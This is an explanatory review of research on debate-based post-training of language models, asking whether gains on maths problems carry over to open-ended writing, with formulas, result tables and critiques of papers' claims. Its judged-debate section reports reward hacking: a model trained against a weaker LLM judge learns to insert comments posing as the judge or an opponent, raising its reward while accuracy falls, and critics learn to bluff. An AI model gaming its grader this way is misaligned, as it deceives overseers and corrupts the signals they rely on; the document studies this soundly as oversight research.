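# Whether debate-based training transfers from structured reasoning to open-ended text generation

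## What debate training is, and what it would mean for it to transfer

Developers first train a large language model on a very large body of writing, then adjust it to follow instructions and solve problems, a stage called post-training. Debate training is a form of post-training in which several models, usually copies of one model, argue over a question. Developers then use the outcome to change the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its responses. They hope that argument exposes mistakes a single model would miss, so that a model can improve without anyone supplying the right answers.

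Nearly all the experiments so far use questions whose answers a program can check, such as school mathematics or multiple-choice science. Conversation, essays and advice have no such answers. In *DEBATE, TRAIN, EVOLVE*, Srivastava, Bi and colleagues (2025) trained models on debates over arithmetic word problems and found gains on other reasoning tests. They noted in their limitations section that applying the method to less structured tasks, such as dialogue and natural language generation, would "require further investigation". To know what to investigate, we need to know where the training signal in a debate comes from, because that signal is the part most likely to fail when the task changes.

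### Three ways to change a model

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate example answers. For each prompt, it raises the probability the model assigns to each token of the example answer. The training data contains no bad answers marked as bad.

Preference learning works from pairs: for one prompt x, a better answer y⁺ and a worse one y⁻. The debate studies mostly use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which compares the current model π with a frozen reference copy, π_ref. Write m(y) = log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) for how far the model has moved towards an answer since training began. DPO then minimises

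−log σ( β [ m(y⁺) − m(y⁻) ] )

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and β sets how sharply the loss reacts to the gap. The loss falls when the model moves towards the better answer more than towards the worse one. Nobody has to say how good either answer is in absolute terms.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning method in which the model writes several answers to the same prompt. A rule scores each answer, and the procedure subtracts the group's average from each score. Suppose four answers score 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.25, so the first gets +0.75 and the others −0.25 each, and the update makes the first more likely and the others less likely. If all four score the same, the adjusted scores are all zero and the model learns nothing from that group. A penalty limits how far training moves the model from its starting point.

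The scoring rule can compare the output with a known answer or check whether it passes a test, and both are called verifiable rewards. Another language model, called an LLM judge, can also score the output. Two further sources of reward are both called debate, though they have little else in common.

### Debating until the models agree

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses consensus debate, in which several copies of a model answer a question separately, read one another's reasoning and revise their answers. In one example, the copies must work out how many gems are in a treasure chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies.

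The first copy set the number of rubies to x, tried some values, and got 40 rubies and 225 gems. The second subtracted 35 from 175 to get 140 rubies, doubled that to get 280 emeralds, and reached a total of 595 gems. After reading this, the first copy switched to 140 rubies but miscounted the emeralds and answered 560. After one more exchange, both copies answered 595, which is correct, though nobody had told either copy that it was.

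Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate*, turned this kind of exchange into training data. They ran debates among three copies of a model and sorted the written solutions by whether they reached the answer most copies gave in the final round. If the gem debate had a third copy and ended with answers of 595, 595 and 560, SFT would train the model to imitate the two solutions that reached 595. DPO would train it to prefer each of those to the solution that reached 560. Under GRPO, the model would attempt the problem from scratch and receive a reward of 1 for each attempt that ended in 595 and 0 otherwise.

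Srivastava and colleagues used a slightly richer reward for GRPO: 2 points for matching the debate's answer, half a point for the required layout, and up to half a point for brevity. An attempt that misses the debate's answer can earn at most 1 point, so a matching attempt always scores higher. Apart from layout and brevity, the reward depends only on whether two short answers are equal. If the copies had settled on 225, the same procedure would have trained the model towards 225.

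### Debating before a judge

The other, older family began with a different problem, which was how people could supervise AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a zero-sum game in which two agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the winner. The proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treated as an empirical claim.

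Irving and colleagues' main illustration was an open-ended question, "Where should I go on vacation?" Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes two weeks. The judge only has to settle the last disputed point, rather than survey every destination. They also considered a request for a 100-page summary of the effects of quantitative easing, with the debaters showing the judge small parts of it. Work on judged debate therefore considered open-ended questions from the start, although the paper's one experiment had agents reveal pixels of handwritten digits to an image classifier.

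*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes a version for language models built at Google DeepMind. Alice writes a solution to a mathematics problem, Bob writes a critique, and a weaker LLM judge reads both and decides whether Alice's final answer is right. The same model plays Alice and Bob under different prompts. The judge votes eight times. Alice's reward is her share of the votes and Bob's is the remainder, so a 6–2 vote for Alice gives her 0.75 and Bob 0.25.

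In the treasure chest problem, if Alice answers 595, Bob has to find fault with sound working, and she could plausibly win the vote 6–2. If she answers 225, Bob only has to point out that 35 fewer than 175 is 140, not 40. If only one of the eight votes then goes to Alice, she gets 0.125 and Bob gets 0.875, and training pushes the model away from that kind of solution and towards that kind of critique.

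This reward never compares 595 with a stored answer. (Kenton and colleagues had an answer key, but in their debate runs they used it only to measure progress.) The reward comes from a judge's verdict on a piece of text, and a judge can give a verdict on an essay as readily as on a sum. So judged debate is the easier of the two families to run on open-ended work, though this leaves open whether the verdict would deserve any trust.

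### Running a debate is not training on one

Most research on debate doesn't update a model's weights. Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, catalogued 151 debate designs from 141 papers. The agents decided the outcome together in 52.3% of the designs, most often on questions with objective answers, and a judge decided in 39.1%, typically on more subjective tasks. Only 2.0% used the results to update the model's weights. The searches ended in July 2025, so the count misses some later training work, but the imbalance is large.

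Like the majority, Du and colleagues held debates only at inference, when a question came in, and merely remarked that the transcripts might serve as training data. The drawback is that every question needs several models and several rounds. To avoid this, Srivastava and colleagues trained on debates so that one model could answer in a single pass. Irving and colleagues had planned for the same thing, since their agents can stop after their opening answers once training is over. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a blog post that shares the DeepMind paper's title, explained that they keep only Alice's first response at deployment, so Bob's critiques matter to them only through their effect on Alice during training.

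The distinction affects what counts as evidence. If three models debate a draft essay and the draft improves, that is evidence that debate can improve a draft. A model trained on a thousand such debates might still not write a better first draft alone.

### From a sum to a short story

"Structured" and "open-ended" name the two ends of a scale. In *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) sorted requests into eight types by how far a response can be verified. An answer to how many divisors 196 has is fully verifiable, an explanation of why Isaac Newton is famous is partly verifiable, and a riddle or a Mother's Day gift idea is not verifiable at all. A task with many right answers isn't necessarily open-ended. "Name one Spanish-speaking country" has plenty, and a program can check any of them. Open-ended tasks lack a single deterministic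 criterion of success, as *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) puts it in different terms, and their outputs often satisfy one part of a request while missing another.

Four examples mark out the scale. The treasure chest sits at the structured end, with one number and one comparison.

A long factual answer, such as a biography, falls partway between structured reasoning and open-ended writing. Du and colleagues could score biographies of 524 computer scientists because they had prepared reference facts for each. Without such facts, the usual approach is to split the text into separate claims and check each against retrieved documents, which *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) describes as too slow for computing rewards live during training. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) compares its own method with two attempts at a workable version: a reward that counts supported claims,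 and a yes-or-no reward for avoiding any contradiction with the documents. Such checks can establish whether statements are true, but whether they are the statements a reader wanted is a matter of opinion, and an LLM judge decides that part of the claim-counting reward.

Summarising is more open-ended. A reader can still check each sentence against the source, but much of the skill is in choosing what to leave out, and two good summaries of the same document may overlap very little. Kenton and colleagues list summarising long or complex material among the tasks that have no ground truth to train on.

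The short story is at the far end, where there is nothing to check and readers disagree. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven readers chose between stories in 60 pairs. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance), was 0.070. In *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026), three raters scored 100 pieces of creative writing, and their agreement was 0.232 on craft and 0.036 on originality.

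Readers may still be able to judge stories despite these figures. The 60 pairs came from strong models and were probably close in quality. In an earlier study with wider gaps between stories, readers' averaged ratings were moderately reliable. Training is harder because it normally involves close calls. GRPO compares several attempts by one model at the same prompt, and those attempts will often be about equally good.

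A single request can also have parts at both ends of the scale, which Brown-Cohen and Kenton call "crisp" and "fuzzy". In their programming example, tests can show that code runs, but not that another programmer could maintain it.

### Two kinds of transfer

Debate training could "transfer" to open-ended text in two senses. In model transfer, a model trained by debate on structured tasks becomes better at open-ended tasks it wasn't trained on. In method transfer, debate training works when developers apply it directly to open-ended tasks.

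A model could carry habits from debate training into open-ended writing (model transfer) even if the training method does not work there, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose a laboratory trains a model on debates over word problems, and the model acquires a habit of rechecking its steps. When asked for a biography, it now leaves out dates it cannot support. The laboratory then tries consensus debate on short stories. Three copies of the model write three different stories, so the method fails because there is no majority from which to compute a reward.

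Now suppose instead that the laboratory runs judged debate on summaries. Bob points out a sentence that the source doesn't support, the judge marks Alice down, and over many rounds her summaries become more faithful. Method transfer holds. A sister model that has debated nothing but sums may go on summarising exactly as it did before. There is a rough precedent for that kind of failure in other reasoning training. The seven story readers gave DeepSeek-R1, which its developers post-trained heavily for reasoning, 42.9% of their votes against its sibling DeepSeek-V3. The uncertainty range includes an even split, so the result is no evidence that R1 writes worse, but it gives no sign of a benefit either. (The two models also differ in other respects, and neither went through debate training as far as the study records.)

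The debate literature uses similar words for both kinds of transfer. Srivastava and colleagues report "cross-domain generalization", and Samanta and colleagues report gains on unseen benchmarks. Both results are model transfer between fairly similar tasks, from mathematics to other mathematics and to multiple-choice questions about science and common sense. The open question that Kenton and colleagues call most critical is whether debate's benefits extend to domains without verifiable ground truth, which is a question about method transfer. In 2025, Srivastava and colleagues left open whether their framework applies to dialogue and generation, which, read most plainly, is also a question about method transfer. Testing for model transfer requires an existing debate-trained model and a sound way to evaluate its writing, while testing for method transfer requires a new training run and a reward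 for open-ended text that is good enough to train on.

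## Training models on the answers their debates agree on

Since January 2025, three research groups have trained models on the answers that copies of the model agree on after debating, and all three found that the models got better at mathematics. Whether the gains could carry over to writing or conversation depends on what improved. Part of the gain seems to come from models learning to finish their answers before they reach the length limit, which has little to do with reasoning and even less with writing.

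### A team of specialised models

A model that trains repeatedly on its own answers tends to stop improving, because its solutions grow alike and each new batch of training data improves it less than the last. Subramaniam, Du and colleagues (2025), in *MULTIAGENT FINETUNING*, tried to prevent this by training several copies of a model on different data and keeping all of them.

Three copies of a model answer 500 problems, read summaries of one another's solutions and answer again. The majority answer in the last round becomes the label. Two models, a generator and a critic, are then trained from each copy. The generator trains on that copy's first-round solutions that reached the label. The critic trains on whole exchanges that ended at the label, including a chosen proportion in which the copy started with a different answer and changed it. At test time, the three generators answer, the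 three critics revise, and a vote decides the final answer.

Since each generator trains only on its own successes, small accidental differences between the copies grow. Subramaniam and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model of three topics. A copy that starts slightly better at topic A gets more of its training examples from A, so it improves further at A. Another copy becomes better at B in the same way.

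The tests used the three easiest of the five levels in MATH, a collection of competition math problems. Phi-3, a Microsoft model with about 4 billion parameters, solved 45.6% of the problems alone. Three untrained copies in debate reached 53.4%. The trained team reached 58.8% after one round of training and 66.0% after five. A single model trained on the debates' majority answers was most accurate after one round, and its solutions became less varied as its accuracy fell.

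Six models working together achieved the 66.0%, but the score of one trained model by itself is more useful for judging transfer. After a round of training on debate answers, one Phi-3 model alone solved 50.2% of the MATH competition problems, 4.6 points more than before. The other three base models gained between 0.6 and 2.1 points, all within one standard error. Results on school word problems were more mixed. Mistral, a 7-billion-parameter model, rose from 35.6% to 51.2% on its own, while GPT-3.5 did not improve. On the competition problems, at least, most of the benefit depends on holding a debate at test time, so someone who asks one model for an essay wouldn't get it.

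### Fitting the team into one model

Srivastava and colleagues designed DTE, named after their paper *DEBATE, TRAIN, EVOLVE*, to produce a single model that could work without a team of debaters. They first found that small models debate badly. Debaters often dropped a correct answer for a wrong one that another debater stated confidently, and they favoured longer solutions whether or not the logic held. The researchers therefore rewrote the prompt to tell each debater to look for errors in its own reasoning, criticise exactly two other solutions, and change its answer only if it can add a new step of reasoning. On GSM-Plus, a set of altered and harder school word problems, the rate at which debaters gave in to others fell from 0.28 to 0.13.

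The debate stops when everyone agrees, or after a fixed number of rounds, when a majority vote decides. The model then attempts each question eight times alone, and GRPO adjusts it. As a formula, the reward for matching the debate, layout and brevity is:

r = 2 · [answer matches the debate's] + 0.5 · [layout] + 0.5 · e^(−length/120)

Length is measured in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. A matching answer of 120 tokens in the right layout scores 2 + 0.5 + 0.18 = 2.68. The same answer with 300 tokens scores 2.54. A wrong answer of 120 tokens in the right layout scores 0.68.

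Srivastava and colleagues also extract a written rationale from each debate, but the reward doesn't depend on it. The model can therefore learn about reasoning only from its own attempts that reach the debate's answer.

The table shows results for six models, whose names include their size in billions of parameters. The first three columns of figures show accuracy on GSM-Plus in per cent, and the rest show changes from the untrained model in percentage points. GSM-Plus is derived from GSM8K, a set of school word problems. ARC-Challenge is a school-level multiple-choice science test, and GPQA is a graduate-level one.

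| Model | GSM-Plus, untrained | Three untrained copies debating | One trained model | GSM8K | MATH | ARC-Challenge | GPQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 42.0 | 53.3 | 55.9 | +10.3 | +7.1 | −0.9 | +0.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 61.8 | 68.0 | 69.5 | +2.0 | +5.7 | +0.4 | +2.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 68.6 | 74.2 | 74.7 | −2.4 | +4.1 | +3.7 | +2.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 71.8 | 77.3 | 78.9 | +0.9 | +3.9 | +2.9 | +2.3 |
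| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.7 | 51.1 | 53.8 | +2.5 | +4.0 | +4.1 | +4.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.6 | 60.8 | 66.2 | +5.1 | +2.7 | +8.9 | +6.6 |
| Mean | 57.6 | 64.1 | 66.5 | +3.1 | +4.6 | +3.2 | +3.2 |

On GSM-Plus, the trained model working alone scores 2.4 points higher on average than the debate it learned from. This is a better result for a single model than Subramaniam and colleagues found on MATH.

The reported gains are probably somewhat too high. An appendix to Srivastava and colleagues' earlier version lists test scores for six training settings, which combine three training lengths with two temperatures (temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words). For GSM8K, GSM-Plus and ARC-Challenge, 15 of the 18 scores reported for trained models equal the best of the six. If the researchers picked settings by looking at test scores, some of the gain is luck. With one setting for all six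 models (2,000 steps at the lower temperature), the mean gain would be 4.8 points on GSM-Plus instead of 8.9, and 0.9 on GSM8K instead of 3.1. The 14-billion-parameter model's reported score of 78.9 is also three points above any score the appendix lists for it, a difference that may be due to a misprint.

A second round of training helped little. Models with 7 billion parameters or more gained at most 0.8 points and more often scored lower, and the smallest model lost 2.8 points on GSM-Plus. Srivastava and colleagues describe this as catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites old abilities, and attribute it to high temperatures in small models. The KL divergence between the smallest model and its predecessor, which measures how much their output probabilities differ, was 0.37 at temperature 1.0 and 0.11 at temperature 0. Srivastava's team therefore lowered the temperature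 between rounds for models of up to 3 billion parameters.

Model size and temperature can't be the whole explanation, though. In the earlier version's appendix, Llama-3B falls from 72.6% on GSM8K to about 3% after 10,000 steps at either temperature, and Llama-8B falls from 81.7% to 0.15% at the lower temperature. A model that scores this low on school arithmetic has probably stopped producing readable answers. Neither version of the paper measures how such training affects a model's conversation or writing.

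### Learning from the minority as well

The third method, Multi-Agent Consensus Alignment (MACA), trains a model towards winning solutions and also away from losing ones. Samanta and colleagues used four models of 2 to 8 billion parameters and 1,500 training questions from each of three mathematics datasets. Each debate lasted two rounds, and no response could exceed 256 tokens (roughly 190 words).

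In one of their transcripts, the debate settles on a wrong answer. Sophia has driven 100 miles on 4 gallons, her tank holds 12 gallons, and the question is how far a full tank will take her. One copy works out 25 miles per gallon and correctly answers 300. The other two muddle the units and answer 48, and after discussion 48 wins. Under DPO, this debate would teach the model to prefer a solution that reaches 48 over the one that reaches 300.

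The method can still work if such cases are rare enough, and on these tasks they seem to be. When Samanta and colleagues replaced the debate's labels with the true answers, which these tasks already have, the results hardly improved. After GRPO training, debates among the Llama-8B copies reached 44.8% on MATH with debate labels and 48.6% with true ones. On GSM8K, they reached 84.2% with debate labels and 83.2% with true ones.

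The choice of training method made a much larger difference. The figures below are for Llama-8B answering alone, in per cent:

| Training | MATH | GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 22.9 | 57.9 |
| SFT on majority solutions | 23.2 | 42.1 |
| GRPO | 29.7 | 62.5 |
| DPO, majority over minority | 46.0 | 77.4 |

Samanta and colleagues attribute the advantage of preference learning to its use of more information. DPO compares two complete solutions, so every step can contribute, whereas GRPO reduces each attempt to a single number. The advantage held for three of the four models. The exception was Phi-4B, which did better with GRPO on two of the three mathematics sets. DPO barely changed its score on MATH (34.60% before and 34.62% after).

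Srivastava and colleagues found the reverse. On GSM-Plus, their Qwen-7B model scored 74.7% with GRPO and 69.9% with DPO, and GRPO also scored higher at the two smaller sizes they compared. The experiments differ in training data and in reward. DTE's GRPO rewards layout and brevity, while MACA's rewards only a matching answer. Nobody has run both methods under the same conditions, so I would not read either result as a general ranking. Both groups agree that imitating majority solutions is the weakest option and sometimes leaves a model worse than it started.

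### Debate against a plain vote

Copies of a model can also produce a label without debating, by each answering once and taking a majority vote, which takes much less compute. Two earlier methods train on these votes. TTRL uses GRPO to reward answers that agree with the vote, and ScPO turns the vote into preference pairs for DPO. Any claim that debate improves training needs a comparison with these methods.

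Samanta and colleagues ran simplified versions of both. The fair comparison is between the two kinds of label under the same update method, and it gives the best evidence that the debate itself helps. With DPO, all four models scored higher on both data sets when trained on debate labels than on plain-vote labels, by an average of 10.9 points on MATH and 4.2 on GSM8K.

This comparison has two weaknesses. First, the debate-trained models also saw other copies' solutions in their training prompts, so the experiment changed two things at once. In a separate test on GSM8K, including those solutions added 0.9 to 1.9 points for a model's first answer and about 3 points for its answer after reading its peers' answers. Second, the tables are inconsistent. Phi-4B's gain on MATH is 6.9 points in this comparison but 0.02 in the main results.

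The comparison has no row for debate labels with GRPO, but the main results report that combination. Compared with the TTRL figures, they show no consistent advantage for either method. On MATH, plain voting gained more for three of the four models. On GSM8K, each method did better on two models, but plain voting had the two worst results, with Llama-3B losing 22 points and Llama-8B losing 13.5. This evidence is weak because the tables are inconsistent with each other, but it suggests that debate's advantage may depend on how the debates are used in training.

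Srivastava and colleagues list no model trained on a plain vote among their baselines, but another of their tests gives indirect evidence about the value of training on votes. They trained three models only on questions that had needed at least one round of criticism, leaving out those on which all the copies agreed immediately. Accuracy on GSM-Plus was 4.4 points lower on average than when they trained on all the questions, a drop equal to nearly half of those models' total gain. The smaller training set accounts for some of the drop, but the omitted labels, which were just unanimous votes, also contributed to the gain.

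*Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extends an earlier statistical model of debate to explain why debate might add so little to a vote. In the model, each debater assigns a weight to every possible answer, and its belief in the right answer, p, is that answer's share of the total weight.

Suppose a debater puts 6 units of weight on the right answer and 4 on a wrong one, so its probability of answering correctly is 0.6. It then reads five answers from copies that are also right 60% of the time, and adds one unit to an answer each time it appears. On average, the right answer gains 3 units and the wrong one gains 2, so the debater's expected probability of answering correctly is 9/15, which is still 0.6. A vote among the debaters may still be more accurate than any one of them, but a vote taken before the debate could have been too.

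To gain from the exchange, a debater has to weigh the arguments for itself. Liu and colleagues call this private critique, and represent it as extra weight that the debater adds using its own judgement. If S is the total weight before the round and C the total added during it, the expected belief becomes

p + δ / (S + C)

where δ is the extra weight that critique puts on the right answer, beyond the share p that it would have got anyway. If our debater adds 5 more units and puts them all on the right answer, then δ = 5 − 5 × 0.6 = 2 and S + C = 20, so its belief rises to 0.7. If it spreads the 5 units in proportion to what it already believed, δ is zero and it learns nothing. On this account, debate is worth as much as the models' ability to tell a sound argument from an unsound one. (The model also needs there to be a right answer, which a short story doesn't have.)

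Liu and colleagues then trained that ability directly with Self-Debate Reinforcement Learning. The model writes eight solutions to a problem, and the procedure selects two of them and presents them to the model as a disagreement to resolve. In the more successful variant, one of the two has the most common answer and the other has the second most common. Training rewards both the original solutions and the resolutions. Unlike the three methods above, this one uses a verifiable reward, which is +1 if the final answer matches the answer key and −1 if it doesn't.

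Liu and colleagues compared their method with the same kind of reinforcement learning without the debate step. Averaged over four sets of competition mathematics, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model answering alone scored 56.3% with their method and 52.7% with the baseline. The difference was larger when five copies debated, at 61.6% against 53.6%. Because their method involves more training updates, they also tried a shorter run with a 4-billion-parameter model. That model still scored higher than the baseline in debate, at 55.8% against 52.9%, but slightly lower when the copies voted with their direct answers, at 51.8% against 52.8%.

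### Better reasoning or more finished answers

In all of these mathematics experiments, an answer counts only if a program can find it. MACA's prompts ask for a number or letter in a box at the end, and a long response may reach the 256-token limit before it gives one.

In an example from Samanta and colleagues, two cyclists set out towards each other from cities 45 miles apart, at 18 and 12 miles per hour. The untrained model set up the wrong equation, got a meeting time of zero hours, flagged this as nonsensical, started again and ran out of tokens mid-sentence. After training, the model added the speeds, divided, and boxed the correct answer of 27 miles. Training improved the reasoning and also made the model more likely to give an answer that could be marked. For Qwen-2B on GSM8K, it cut unreadable responses from 13.8% to 0.6%.

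The effect is clearest in MACA's transfer results on two multiple-choice tests not used in training, GPQA and CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning, with five options per question). The right-hand columns show the gain in points after DPO training on each mathematics set and on all three together.

| Model and test | Guessing | Untrained | MATH | GSM8K | MathQA | All three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
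| Qwen-2B, GPQA | 25 | 0.5 | +6.0 | +5.3 | +12.8 | +16.3 |
| Llama-3B, GPQA | 25 | 0.7 | +5.4 | +6.3 | +9.8 | +10.7 |
| Qwen-2B, CommonsenseQA | 20 | 3.8 | +19.8 | +43.0 | +54.0 | +59.6 |
| Llama-3B, CommonsenseQA | 20 | 53.0 | +7.4 | +10.6 | +11.6 | +11.0 |

Random guessing on a four-way choice scores about 25%, so weak chemistry cannot explain Qwen-2B's initial score of 0.5%. Most of its responses almost certainly contained no readable letter. After training on all three sets it reached 16.8%, which is still below chance. Samanta and colleagues present the 16.3-point rise as strong generalisation to an unseen benchmark, but a below-chance score cannot show that a model reasons better about science.

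Two other comparisons support this reading. An untrained Llama model of the same size scored 26.1% on GPQA under Srivastava and colleagues' test conditions, rather than 0.7%. MathQA, the only one of the three training sets with multiple-choice answers, gives the largest gain of any single set in every row of the table. MathQA uses the same prompt as GPQA and CommonsenseQA, so training on it also gives the model practice in boxing a letter as its answer.

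Some evidence suggests that the models also reason better. Llama-3B already scored well above chance on CommonsenseQA, and it still gained up to 11.6 points. Samanta and colleagues report that MACA's improvements persist when they lift the token limit at test time, and they conclude that most of the gain comes from reasoning. The trained models also solved more problems when given 20 attempts at each and only one had to be right, a measure on which an occasional cut-off answer should matter less. My guess is that on mathematics MACA improves both reasoning and the ability to finish an answer within the token limit, and that its largest transfer figures mostly reflect the latter.

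This explanation is less plausible for DTE, because its untrained models start from respectable scores. But DTE explicitly rewards layout and brevity, and the earlier version's appendix describes further rewards for numeric answers and correct tags, so its gains also mix the two. Essays have no boxed final answer, and none of these tests show whether a habit of reaching the point quickly would improve an essay or leave it underdeveloped.

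### How far the gains travel

The abstract of *DEBATE, TRAIN, EVOLVE* reports an average gain of 5.8% on all benchmarks other than GSM-Plus. In the body of the paper, Srivastava and colleagues instead give 5.8% as the gain on GSM-Plus after training on GSM8K, though their table shows an average of 5.1 points for that gain. This is a much narrower result, because GSM-Plus is an extension of GSM8K that uses altered school word problems.

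The gains were smaller on tests less like the training data. After training on GSM8K, the six models improved by an average of 2.5 points on ARC-Challenge, 1.7 on ARC-Easy, and 1.7 on CommonsenseQA, where the smallest model lost 2.2. The average gain over all four tests was 2.7 points, less than half the 5.8% claimed in the abstract. The conference version kept that claim. It added MATH and GPQA to the main results, raising the number of benchmarks from five to seven, but added neither to the transfer table.

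Subramaniam and colleagues tested transfer between even more similar tasks. They trained teams on MATH or on plain arithmetic and tested them on GSM8K, where the teams beat baselines trained on GSM8K itself. This is a good result, but the training and test tasks are both mathematics. They also found a gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, but they had trained on MMLU questions, so the gain involves no transfer between kinds of task.

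Only one test in the four papers lacks checkable answers, and it is in an appendix to Liu and colleagues. In that test, models trained only on mathematics summarised news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Liu and colleagues scored the summaries by ROUGE, which measures how much wording a summary shares with a reference summary. This is a crude measure because a good summary can use different words. The three columns below give ROUGE-L, the version based on the longest sequence of words in common.

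| Training on mathematics | First draft | After one round of debate | After two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without debate | 23.8 | 22.4 | 21.9 |
| With debate, random pairs | 23.7 | 22.8 | 22.5 |
| With debate, most common answers paired | 24.2 | 23.0 | 21.8 |

The first column matters most for model transfer because it shows what one model writes unaided. In that column, one form of debate training scores 0.4 points above the baseline and the other 0.1 below. Liu and colleagues give no margin of error, and such small differences in opposite directions are what we would expect if debate training had no effect on summaries. Debating the summaries lowered their scores whichever way the models had trained.

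The same appendix tests the models on HH-RLHF, a collection of paired chatbot responses in which people marked the one they preferred. The test is related to open-ended generation but doesn't require it. Debate training on mathematics raised the models' agreement with people's choices from 43.7% to 46.0% or 49.5%, depending on how the training paired solutions, still below the 50% expected from random choice. Liu and colleagues call the summarisation gains modest and suggest that open-ended generation may need debate training on material closer to the task.

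## Training models to win debates before a judge

Judged debate could in principle be used on essays, but researchers have trained models with it almost entirely on questions with known answers, because an answer key lets them check whether a model that wins more debates is also right more often. In the most thorough experiment, debate training beat training with the same judge and no opponent by about two percentage points. The critics in these experiments also learned to bluff, a problem that anyone training models on debates about essays will have to address.

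### Debates about short stories

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported the first clear success. It used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about short stories. Two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model read the story, and one had to defend the right answer while the other defended the most tempting wrong one. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo fine-tuned on human verdicts, saw only the speeches and the passages of the story that the debaters quoted.

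One question was why a family was travelling together. The first debater answered that they were missionaries who wanted to colonise new planets, and quoted a character's plan to have "all the babies we want". The second answered that they wanted to make money, and quoted Grampa's boast about his hundred million dollars.

During training, the model wrote two alternative speeches at each turn. The judge's final confidence in the speaker's side, averaged over the ways the debate continued, gave each speech a reward r. Ordinary DPO would record only which speech did better. Arnesen and colleagues also used the size of the difference, by setting a target for how strongly the model should prefer speech y₁ to speech y₂:

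P(y₁ preferred) = σ( 7 [ r(y₁) − r(y₂) ] )

If y₁ leaves the judge 80% confident and y₂ leaves it 60% confident, the target is σ(1.4), or about 0.80. At 70% and 69%, the target is 0.52, and training on the pair hardly changes the model.

Training raised the debaters' win rate against other versions of themselves from 31% to 67%. The judge also became 4 percentage points more accurate, although nobody had trained it on these debates or rewarded the debaters for its accuracy. Arnesen and colleagues then trained a single model to persuade the judge without an opponent, a setup called consultancy. That model also became more persuasive, but the judge did not become more accurate.

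Rebuttal seems to have contributed little. On average across all stages of training, the judge was right 77% of the time after a debate, 75% after reading two consultants who argued opposite sides without seeing each other's speeches, and 68% after a single consultant. Most of debate's advantage over a single consultant therefore came from the judge hearing both cases. Irving and colleagues had expected it to come from debaters exposing each other's errors.

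The speeches are free-form text, and the trained debaters quoted nearly twice as many words from the story as the untrained ones. Their win rates with the first judge also correlated strongly with their win rates with a second judge that had played no part in training. The correlation was 0.98 for the debaters and 0.51 for the consultants. This suggests that the debaters had learned to argue better in general, rather than just to exploit the first judge's quirks.

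But the debaters did not choose which answer to defend. The experiment could show that debate helps a judge choose between two answers, but not that a model trained this way gives better answers itself. Testing that requires the model to propose its own answers.

### Alice, Bob and a weaker judge

Kenton and colleagues did let Alice propose her own answers. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on problems resembling those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong secondary-school students. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights stayed fixed. On its own, the judge solved 66.7% of the validation problems, which were kept out of training. The model being trained started slightly below that level and soon passed it. Kenton and colleagues wanted the judge to be weaker than the model it graded because they expect laboratories to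 use each generation of models to grade the next.

If Alice receives a share r of the judge's votes, Bob receives 1 − r. Both reason privately before they write, and the judge sees only the finished text. Alice can write as much as she likes, but Bob loses reward for every word beyond a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words.

Each training batch was split evenly between the two roles. To train Alice, the model wrote several solutions to one problem, and each solution received one critique. To train Bob, it wrote several critiques of one solution. In both cases, the reward showed which of several attempts at the same task had done best with the judge.

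In the single-player baseline, which used the same judge but no Bob, Alice learned to insert comments in which she posed as the judge or an opponent. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained such comments. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell.

To follow this process, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) between the judge's verdicts and the truth. It is 1 if the judge is always right and 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to the truth:

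MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √( (TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN) )

TP is the number of correct solutions that the judge accepts, and FN is the number that it rejects. FP is the number of wrong solutions that it accepts, and TN is the number that it rejects.

Suppose Alice writes 100 solutions, of which 70 are right. At first the judge accepts 65 of the right ones and 10 of the wrong ones, which gives a Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) of 0.63. Later, when Alice has learned to sound convincing, the judge accepts 69 of the right ones and 27 of the wrong ones, and the MCC drops to 0.20. The share of solutions accepted has risen from 75% to 96%, yet Alice solves no more problems than before. Kenton and colleagues define reward hacking as a fall in MCC during training. The MCC fell steadily in the single-player runs but took much longer to fall under debate.

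### How much debate training gained

The table gives the highest accuracy on the validation problems under each kind of reward.

| Source of reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge, no opponent | 3 | 72.6 |
| Judge, with debate | 4 | 74.7 |
| Answer key | 1 | 77.3 |

Training on the answer key serves as an approximate ceiling, so the natural question is how far debate moved the model from the baseline towards it. With one more decimal place, the calculation is

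(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 0.45

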